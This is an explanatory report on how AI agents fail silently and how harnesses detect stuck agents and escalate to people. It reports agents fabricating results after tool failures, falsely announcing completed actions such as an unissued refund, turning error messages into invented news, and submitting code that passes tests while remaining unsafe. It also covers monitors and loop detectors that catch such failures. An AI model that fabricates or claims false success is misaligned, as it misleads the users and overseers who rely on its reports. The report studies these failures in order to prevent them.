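# Alarms and escalation to people when an AI agent gets stuck

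## What alarms, escalation and silent failure mean

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, queries databases, sends messages and acts on the results. Sometimes it cannot finish the task properly because data is missing, two instructions conflict or it lacks a permission, and someone may need to know. In engineering, an alarm is a message that needs a response, and escalation means handing the problem to someone with more authority.

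For example, a company might run an agent overnight to match 400 supplier invoices to payments in its bank feed, a list of transactions that the bank's computers supply on request. The company has paid all 400 invoices, so the feed should have 400 lines, but it returns only 250, with a status code that means success. No error appears anywhere, and the finance team won't arrive until eight in the morning.

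This is an ordinary fault. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. When they asked for more records per page than the database allowed, 6 of the 14 they could test returned fewer records with a success status and no error. These databases don't belong to banks, but an unreported page limit would produce the same short feed.

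### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model by itself turns text into text. It answers one prompt and stops, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). To get anything from the bank, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software, called the harness, reads the request, sends it off, and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. This exchange is a tool call. The harness also runs the loop from one step to the next and enforces limits, such as a maximum number of steps. Practitioners summarize this arrangement as "agent = model + harness." In the invoice job, the model judges whether an invoice and a payment belong together. The harness fetches the feed and could also count the lines.

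People use "harness" loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for the few routines that run tool calls. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a test with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what the model sees; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last condition matters most for alarms, because if ordinary code counts 250 lines, the count stays at 250 whatever the model later writes about it.

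### Events, log entries, alarms and escalation

An event is anything that happens during the run, such as the arrival of the bank's reply. A log entry is the stored record of an event: "02:14, bank feed, success, 250 lines." An alarm reports a condition that needs a response: "The bank feed is 150 lines short, and 150 invoices are on hold until someone requests the rest." The low line count is already in the log entry, but probably nobody will read the entry until something else has gone wrong.

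*A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Bjorklund, 2019), an internet standard for network equipment, defines an alarm as an undesirable state that requires corrective action. By design, this definition excludes ordinary events, and it makes the alarm a lasting state, separate from the messages that report it. If the agent requests the feed ten times and gets 250 lines each time, the log gains ten entries, but there is only one alarm.

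Escalation passes a decision to someone else. The same message often raises an alarm and escalates, but either can happen without the other. The harness might raise an alarm about the feed and let the agent carry on with the 250 payments it has, or it might send a person the decision about the other 150 invoices. Some designs define escalation more strictly. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation suspends the agent until a higher authority replies, whether that is a person, an agent with more permissions or an external workflow. In the paper's example, a plan that exceeds a risk threshold goes to a human approver, and the agent waits for a yes or a no. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a set level as typical triggers for such a halt.

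An escalation also needs someone assigned to respond to it. Otherwise, a message sent at two in the morning is in practice logged and left unanswered. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving an agent more freedom only where each safety property has a measurable signal, a control action fixed in advance and a clearly assigned owner for escalations.

### Loud and silent failure

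In a loud failure, an error appears in the text that the model reads next, such as "access denied" from the bank's server or a notice that the request timed out. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives three conditions for a silent failure: the tool call appears to succeed, the information it returns is insufficient for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the shortfall to the agent or user who relies on the information. Its example is a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records".

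A failure can go silent between the tool and the agent, as when the short feed arrives with a success code, or between the agent and the person. If the bank refuses the request outright and the agent's morning summary omits the refusal, the agent knows about the failure but the finance team doesn't. An agent can also catch a failure that the tool didn't report, by counting the lines in the feed, and alert the team. People who rely on the work need to hear about failures, so in this report a failure is silent if its signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

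Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally disclosed loud failures, such as an authorization error, in single-tool tests, but often failed to mention that a result might be cut short. This observation is qualitative, and they report no rate.

### Four courses open to a stuck agent

An agent retries first, and it is not yet stuck while it is still retrying. But retrying can't fix some failures. For example, a request that hits a page limit returns the same 250 lines every time. Once retries run out, the agent can guess, substitute something weaker, stop, or ask for help.

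If the agent guesses, it might treat every payment missing from the feed as never made. At eight the team finds a tidy report that lists 250 invoices as paid and 150 as overdue. If the payment software acts on the overdue list, the company pays 150 suppliers twice.

An agent can fail silently without noticing that anything is wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported 32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows". It had added those rows correctly, but the true total was 48,750. They call accepting faulty data on first contact *silent ingestion*, and they class the resulting answer as a fabrication, meaning a specific result, stated as fact, that the agent never obtained.

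Software engineers call substitution a fallback. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, defines it as using "a different mechanism to achieve the same result", whereas a retry repeats the same action. The invoice agent could match the remaining 150 invoices against the company's own payment instructions, which record what the company meant to pay rather than what left the account. All 400 invoices would then have a match by morning. The fallback is silent if the agent reports only that total, and declared if it adds that 150 of the matches lack confirmation from the bank, so that the team can decide whether they are good enough.

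Even an honest fallback can do damage. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers read the shipping speeds shown on its site from a cache, a fast local copy, and queried the main database directly whenever the cache failed. When all the caches failed at about the same time, the direct queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped the company's fulfillment centers worldwide. The fallback was only meant to keep delivery times on the page. Amazon's engineers had written it in advance, so a colleague could have reviewed it, whereas an AI agent can improvise a fallback overnight that nobody has seen.

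If the agent just stops, it makes no false claim about any invoice, but it also notifies nobody. The team finds out only when someone opens the file and sees 250 matches, 150 blanks and a run that ended at 02:14. That could be at eight that morning or at the end of the month.

An agent that stops can also give a false reason for stopping. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe an agent that requests an account balance and gets back an unreadable string with the status "ok". The agent might honestly report that the value was unreadable, pass on the string with a warning, invent a balance, or say that it can't access account balances. Sethi and colleagues count both the invented balance and the last reply as dishonest, since the agent has a tool for accessing balances. In the invoice job, a reply like the last one would lead the finance team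 to try to fix permissions that weren't broken.

If the agent asks for help, it matches 250 invoices and leaves 150 on hold. It sends a message explaining that the feed came back short and proposing to request the rest in smaller pages. Someone approves this at five past eight, and the job finishes before nine. Asking takes a few minutes of a person's attention and delays the job by several hours, which is acceptable for this task but wouldn't be for some others.

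Agents in use do stop to ask people for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used a model to classify why the agent had stopped. In 35% of cases, the agent was offering the user a choice between approaches. In 13% it was asking the user to clarify a vague request, in 12% it lacked credentials or access, and in 11% it was seeking approval before acting. These were interactive sessions with a user close by. An overnight job has no such user, so each question can delay the work for longer.

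### Two opposed errors

An agent that can call a person can make two kinds of mistake. It can stay silent when a person is needed, as when it reports 150 paid invoices as overdue without alerting anyone. It can also call when no one is needed, as when it wakes an accountant because rounding made a payment differ from its invoice by two cents. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), a paper about physical objects that act as agents, says that systems become dashboards if they always escalate and risk overreach if they never do.

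Measurements suggest that the same agents can often miss real failures and also often raise false alarms, so they aren't simply too bold or too cautious. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

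Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and that 50 of them return a plausible wrong value (the 50 is an assumption, and real rates will vary a great deal). If the agent catches 58.8% of the wrong values, it finds about 29 and misses 21. If it also wrongly flags 26.8% of the 950 sound results, it raises about 255 false alarms. If every complaint went to a person, that person would get about 284 messages, nine in ten of them groundless, and would still not hear about 21 faults. Treating a result as a problem is a lower bar than calling someone, so a sensible design would filter out most of these messages, but the filter could also miss real faults and let false alarms through.

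A missed call can lead to 150 double payments, while a needless one takes a few minutes. On a single night, it would be worth accepting many needless calls to avoid one miss. Over many nights this tradeoff gets worse, because people who get groundless messages stop reading them and then miss the warranted one too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore judges escalation messages by whether engineers learn to ignore them.

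The number of times an agent asks for help doesn't show whether it is asking needlessly or failing to ask when it should. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could reflect good judgment, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out, someone would have to know which of those tasks needed a person.

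### Older alarms, and what a language model changes

Alarms that call a person are much older than AI agents. Refinery and power station control rooms, telephone networks, aircraft cockpits and hospital wards all use equipment that calls someone when a reading goes wrong, and software companies page an engineer when a service starts to fail. These fields learned, often through bad experience, to use alarms sparingly. Vallin and Bjorklund trace how the definition of an alarm, once any deviation from normal operation, moved toward an undesired state that requires an operator to act.

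Language models change the kind of evidence that a failing component leaves behind. A broken pressure gauge may stick at a normal reading, but an AI agent can also write a false explanation that it checked the pressure and found it normal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, while the airline's database has no record of either. Advani calls this *false success*.

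Such messages can mislead a checker as well as a customer. Advani had five language models judge, from transcripts of customer-service tasks, whether an agent had finished its job. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated transcripts with confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, regardless of what had happened. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

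According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, without a check that the agent can run, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". In the invoice job, the check could be a single comparison in the harness of 400 invoices against 250 lines. If nobody has written it, the finance team may open a summary at eight that reads "400 invoices processed, no exceptions" and have no reason to look at the feed.

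## How agents fail without anyone noticing

The summary the finance team reads at eight can be wrong for several reasons. The agent may have assumed the short feed was complete, or it may have reported work it never did. Ordinary code may have caught an error from the bank and passed on an empty list instead. The agent may also have read an error message as payment data. These failures need different remedies, and the evidence on some is much better than on others.

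### Faulty data accepted on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment to find out what agents do when a tool fails. The agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, on 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls. In each run, the researchers broke a particular call in one of nine ways. Retrying fixed timeouts, network errors and locked databases half the time, but it never fixed missing files, denied permissions, login demands, garbled output, crashed commands or partial results. Every task had another route to the right answer, so an agent could still finish without the broken call.

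The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, they reached the right answer in 45.6%, failed honestly (which includes giving no answer) in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and the other three in 19% to 26%. An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, 62.9% against 67.6%, but fabricated more than three times as often.

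The kind of fault made a large difference, as six of the nine show:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

When the system denied permission, agents mostly reported that they couldn't get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, they fabricated more often than they admitted failure. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In those runs, the call had returned something the fault couldn't cut, such as a single row.

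Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply caused the fabrication by varying only what the broken call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, in about 20% after a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% after an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated almost regardless of what it received, with rates of 37% after partial data and 33% after a refusal.

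One might suppose that agents make things up in desperation, after many failed retries. The results for faults that never clear up point the other way:

| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so runs with truncated data land in the top row by default, and the table therefore doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. In runs where the agent was denied permission or told to log in, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The table is still evidence against desperation as the main cause of fabrication. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the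 agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

Reasoning in writing seems to help an agent notice the problem. When agents had to act without first reasoning in text, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor with two parts. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the run once an error had appeared, and ordinary code checked the final answer. The code rejected an answer if none of its main figures appeared in the tool outputs. For sums, averages and counts, it redid the arithmetic from the rows the agent had retrieved. The agent could revise a rejected answer once. With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct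 answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

The monitor helped much less with partial results, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated result produces no error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Redoing the arithmetic doesn't help either, because an agent that adds up half a table gets the right sum for that half. In the invoice job, this monitor could confirm all 250 matches and still not detect the 150 missing payments.

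All four agents were weaker than the monitoring model, and stronger agents may do better. Still, DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial results.

An agent can also build on its own earlier mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Agents that completed most of the requests when given them one at a time completed only about half of the chains. Once verified, code written by agents was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so the failures came from mistakes that the agents hadn't noticed. When asked to review work, the agents could barely tell whether it was correct.

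### Work reported as finished

An agent can receive correct data and still report something that never happened, like the airline agent that announced a refund nobody had issued. To see how common this is, Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark. The conversations involve airline, retail and telecom customers, with agents from eight model families. The benchmark compares the final database with what it should contain, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

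The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these (36%), the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action. These false successes made up about 6% of all conversations. In another 753 failures, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a hand check of 200 messages matched the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

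The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was nearly half in the airline and retail conversations but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of things independently, which may have deterred the agents from falsely claiming success, or at least exposed the problem before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three domains worked this way, and it had just 15 false successes.

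Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning at length, which seems to contradict the finding that reasoning reduces fabrication. But Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without reasoning, whereas Advani compared different models. When Advani read Qwen's reasoning, much of it argued that the action should have succeeded without checking whether it had, and such reasoning can't catch a missing refund.

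A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents run errands in simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. Some of these agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. Advani left out two agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. In a typical false success, the agent looked up a lot of information, changed nothing and declared the task done.

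Advani's model judges were poor at spotting false successes, and lack of information doesn't explain why. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.632 with the full task specification and 0.640 without it, where 0.5 is chance. It did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which fits the finding that confident wording misled the judges. The judges also rated honest failures as less successful than false successes. A company that ranked its agents with a judge like this would tend to prefer the ones that falsely claimed success.

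On AppWorld, the judges saw only lists of requests to the apps, with no confident prose to mislead them, but they still failed because they tended to assume that a long list meant the task was finished. When Advani told them explicitly that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o improved to 0.537, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

A much simpler program, which learned the words and word pairs that go with false success, did better on the customer-service conversations. If a company can review one conversation in ten, the program's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the selected conversations would be false alarms, though, and the program lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting an admission of failure in a confident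 style also changed the program's classification in 20% to 25% of cases. Because the program only recognizes phrasing, someone or something still has to check the database to know whether a refund exists.

Even a direct check catches only the problems it tests for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 attempts by agents to write or repair code with security flaws, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available tests but was unsafe. In one case, an agent had to fix a program that outsiders could trick into running their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. In some systems, a second agent reviewed the code, but in the confirmed cases the reviewers did not stop the unsafe code. All of the agents ran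 on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

### Errors swallowed by code

When an operation fails, many programming languages raise an exception, a signal that stops the program unless other code catches it. That code can deal with the problem or carry on as if nothing had happened, which engineers call swallowing the error. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that tries to save data and, if saving fails, writes a warning to the log and returns the status "ok". In the invoice job, the harness might catch a timeout from the bank and return an empty list of payments. The model would then get no sign of a fault, and it would look as if the company had paid nobody.

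Coding agents may write this kind of code more often than people do. Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner found 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file. Badly handled exceptions accounted for much of the gap, with 263 cases in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The two groups were level on other checks, except that people did worse at supervising background tasks.

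This evidence is suggestive at best. Parris wrote the scanner to look for the failures the theory predicted, and it grades severity by rules of thumb. The files also came from different projects, which may have needed different error handling. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, the overall gap was smaller and Python showed no difference.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that forbids silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". The prompt also tells the agent to proceed on reasonable assumptions and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. An agent can follow both instructions by stating its assumptions, but a user who wants to hear about every gap would need to change the second instruction.

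An error message can also lose the details that explain the failure before it reaches a person. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that Wu has run on a single Mac since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send digests. For two days the evening digest failed because the daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply explained this, but three layers of software each shortened it, until only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" was left.

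Cloud engineers call a related problem "gray failure," a term that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. Part of a system works badly and users notice, but the monitoring software reports that it is healthy.

### The case for fallbacks

Fallbacks keep services running, and many are a good idea. If a currency service is down for an hour, yesterday's exchange rate may be fine for a draft report, and nobody wants to be called about it at night. Wu's assistant can switch automatically among eight model providers, so the day's jobs can continue if one fails. Parris accepts that some code should continue after an error. The scan found scattered fallbacks about as often in files written by people as in files written by AI.

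Agents also need some freedom to work around obstacles. Kaynar and colleagues counted valid workarounds as correct, and these were common. When a file was missing, retrying never brought it back, but agents still got the right answer in 58.6% of those runs, mostly by another route. In a separate test, the researchers let agents repair file permissions, and DeepSeek-V4's success on denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. A company might not want an agent changing permissions overnight, but an agent that stopped at every obstacle would be of little use.

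Programmers can make a substitution explicit. In *LACUNA* (2026), a program calls an agent much as it would call any other function, and the agent replies with code that must pass the compiler's checks. If the agent can't produce acceptable code within a set number of tries, the call raises an exception, and a fallback runs only where the programmer has written one. However, an exception from an unrelated call nested deeper in the agent's code can also trigger the fallback. Another version of the call avoids this problem by returning either the result or the error details, so the surrounding code can check which it received.

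But the people who depend on a fallback may not notice when it takes effect, even if it is visible in the code. One component of Wu's assistant looked for a settings file in three places and didn't find it, so it fell back to running without its filter and recorded this in the log. Nobody read the log entry, and the component ran unfiltered for five days.

### Errors retold as news

A conventional program that receives an error message in place of data will usually crash or display nonsense. A language model can turn the same message into a readable paragraph. One of Wu's jobs reads some 290 notes at night, asks a model to pick out signals from them, and asks again for connections between the signals. One night the following happened:

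1. A malformed character in text copied from the web cut a request short, and the server rejected it with error 400.
2. A logging routine wrote the error message to the same output channel that carried results.
3. The calling script collected everything on that channel and stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a signal, many times over.
4. The model, asked to connect the signals, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
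5. The system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Wu calls this kind of failure *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into a coherent but false report. The most important fix was a short instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel.

Text other than error messages can also create false context. In another incident, the assistant stored a system alert in its chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model answered with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In a third case, a job gave the model a list of real, relevant new papers. The model inferred that the user's own project had shipped, and it announced the release.

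A script can also fabricate output without a model. When the model that wrote a weekly review failed, a fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written them.

As with the agent that added up half a table, the model in these cases treated whatever it received as sound. These failures may be harder to spot, because the result can be about a different subject. Someone who reads about trouble at Hugging Face has no reason to suspect a malformed character in a note.

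### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

Wu documented 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, and sorted them by how the signal got lost:

| Class | What happened | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Sound code behaved differently on the production machine | 1, with 6 smaller events | A monitoring script's alarm was disabled by an old version of the Mac's shell |
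| Wrong design assumptions | The code relied on something that wasn't true | 4 | The settings file was in none of the expected places |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | Software dropped the error or its cause | 5 | The "Bad Gateway" message |
| Fabrication | A model or a script turned bad input into a plausible report | 4 | The platform crisis |
| Operational omissions and blind spots | Someone forgot a step, or a diagnostic tool failed quietly | 8 | A finished job that nobody had put on the schedule |

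The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The shortest began when the agent finished a task and saved a note about it under a file name reserved for the system. That file contains an instruction for the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention. Another component deletes the acknowledgment from outgoing messages, so the user wrote to the assistant for 13 hours and received no reply.

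In the 60-day case, macOS blocked scheduled jobs from writing backups to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic process recorded as normal. Ordinary software can also accept faulty data the first time it receives it.

About 70% of the failures were found when a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, such as a shallow or missing digest. Meanwhile, the system's 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks mostly passed. The study's design partly explains this contrast, since any failure the tests caught never became a silent incident. But 67 of the checks had also been running empty code for months, which Wu discovered only when a deliberate breakage failed to trigger one of them. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that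 checks added afterwards would largely stop 13 from recurring.

The incidents are detailed enough to show that each of these failures can happen in a working system, but they all come from a single assistant on a single Mac, and I would not expect the same percentages elsewhere. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents together with Claude, which had helped build the system and also drafted the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification. Some of the timings are loose, since the fabrications supposedly went unnoticed for hours or days, but the leftover headings passed for a review for weeks. The record also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, so the longest may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. The 70% partly reflects how unusually attentive Wu was, setting aside half an hour a week to read the output.

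### Why scoring rewards guesses

Some of this behavior may come from the way developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with a probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a coding agent's repair passes a project's tests. An agent that reports a blocker there is certain to score zero, whereas one that invents a repair scores zero only if the repair fails.

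OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. But if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

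Kalai and colleagues propose to state such a penalty in the test's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. An agent that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

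The calculation is correct. Chasing these scores has likely made models guess more, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Scoring is also not the only cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning to predict the next word already produces errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training data, even if the data contain no mistakes. Parris similarly suggests that models may swallow errors because people who rate code during training punish a crash more than a wrong result. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the same model before and after such training, which Parris lists as a next step.

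Scoring can explain why a model guesses when it is unsure, but an agent that adds up half a table may not be unsure. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after denied permissions and from 13% to 7% after login demands, but went from 38% to 40% when the agents received partial results. Better scoring probably wouldn't help with partial results either, because an agent can't report that 150 payments are missing if it hasn't noticed.

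## Detecting that an agent is stuck

Many harnesses check for signs of trouble instead of relying on the agent to notice them. Repetition is the easiest sign to check for. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. The repeat uses time and money without adding information.

Chen and colleagues ran agents on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks with tools. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of tasks when given its full history. It looped in 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with a summary to stay within the limit on how much text a model can read. Across six models working with summaries, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

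A single repeat is weak grounds for an alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs, so an alarm at the first repeat would have interrupted slightly more successes than failures. Most detectors therefore wait for several repeats.

### Repeated calls and errors

The simplest detector counts identical recent tool calls. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the harness reduces each call's tool name and arguments to a short fingerprint and compares the last 20, which catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added this after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The existing step limit would have ended those runs much later.

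OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, also compares results. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the software checks for five patterns by default and can halt the run when it finds one:

| Pattern since the last user message | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times |
| Same action, ending in an error | 3 times |
| Agent messages with no user input or progress in between | 3 messages |
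| Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Errors because the history no longer fits the model's input | Repeated |

An older copy of the OpenHands code gives more exact rules. The error rule requires three identical actions that each end in an error, but the error messages may differ. The message rule requires three identical agent messages with no tool result between them. The alternation rule checks the last six steps, three of each action, rather than six full cycles. The last rule applies after ten attempts to shorten the history with nothing else between them.

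Other harnesses use very different thresholds. The harness Fan, Zhang and colleagues built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight if they all fail. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, has a guard, described in *Tool-loop detection*, that attaches a warning to the third identical call and ends the turn at the twentieth.

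A low threshold catches loops sooner but also interrupts sensible retries. If each retry has a 50% chance of succeeding after a timeout, one timeout in four will lead to three failures in a row, which is enough to trigger OpenHands' error rule.

All of these counters can miss a loop if small details change between repetitions. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* warns that calls never match if the model puts a new timestamp in each one, and lets developers specify which inputs to compare. OpenHands compares the agent's written reasoning along with the action, so it would probably also fail to detect an agent that repeats a call but rewords its reasoning.

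### Alternation between two actions

An agent can also alternate between two calls. This pattern never triggers OpenClaw's guard, which compares each call only with the one before it. An earlier design had a separate detector for it. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, written for another agent framework, responds when two calls have alternated twice. OpenRouter keeps a separate count for each tool, and calls to other tools don't reset it.

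A rule that detects cycles of two calls misses a cycle of three. The definition that Chen and colleagues use would catch it because it compares each step with every earlier step in the run, but it also counts every harmless repeat.

### No measurable progress

A progress detector tracks a number that should change as the work advances, such as the count of matched invoices or passing tests, rather than the agent's calls. It raises an alarm when that number stays the same for a set number of steps. This catches an agent that tries something slightly different each time without making progress.

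Many tasks have no such number, so a model has to judge whether the agent is stuck. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a manager agent coordinates several others and keeps a ledger of their progress. When progress stalls, the manager makes a new plan, which a person can review first. The example settings allow three stalls, two resets and ten rounds. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) gives a finished run to a separate model and asks it to mark the steps where the agent was stuck and explain why. One criterion is a lack of meaningful progress for "several steps", and the model has to decide how many that is.

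Progress measures can make a working agent look stuck or a failing one look productive. An agent fixing a bug may read files for twenty steps before it finds the cause, and the number of passing tests won't change until then. An agent matching invoices may steadily increase its count of matches even though the matches are wrong. Camunda's *Detect off-rail agents*, a guide to the company's process-automation software, advises against relying on any single indicator. It recommends checking whether the agent has stayed in one state unusually long, whether its calls and text consumption keep climbing, and whether comparable runs finished sooner.

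### Spent budgets

A budget limits steps, time or money, and the harness stops the run when the agent reaches that limit. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps per task, and Chen and colleagues allowed 30 rounds. The limit applies regardless of why an agent is stuck, so it can end loops that other measures miss. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, the harness detected repeated calls 14 times and told the model to write its summary. This ended 12 of the loops, and the other two continued until they reached the cap on calls.

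A budget stops a stuck agent late, and it can also stop an agent that just has a long task. Camunda therefore warns operators when a run nears its limit, so they can check the run before it gets there. It recommends sending the limit error to a human reviewer and raising the limit only if normal runs often come close to it, since a higher limit also lets a stuck agent run longer.

A budget also has to cover the part of the program that repeats. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. In one of these loops, the program kept calling the model as long as its responses included web search requests. The code contained an exit command, but it only exited a smaller loop inside the main one. The scanner finds only loops that are visible in the source code, so the true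 number is probably higher.

### Ten steps of the invoice job

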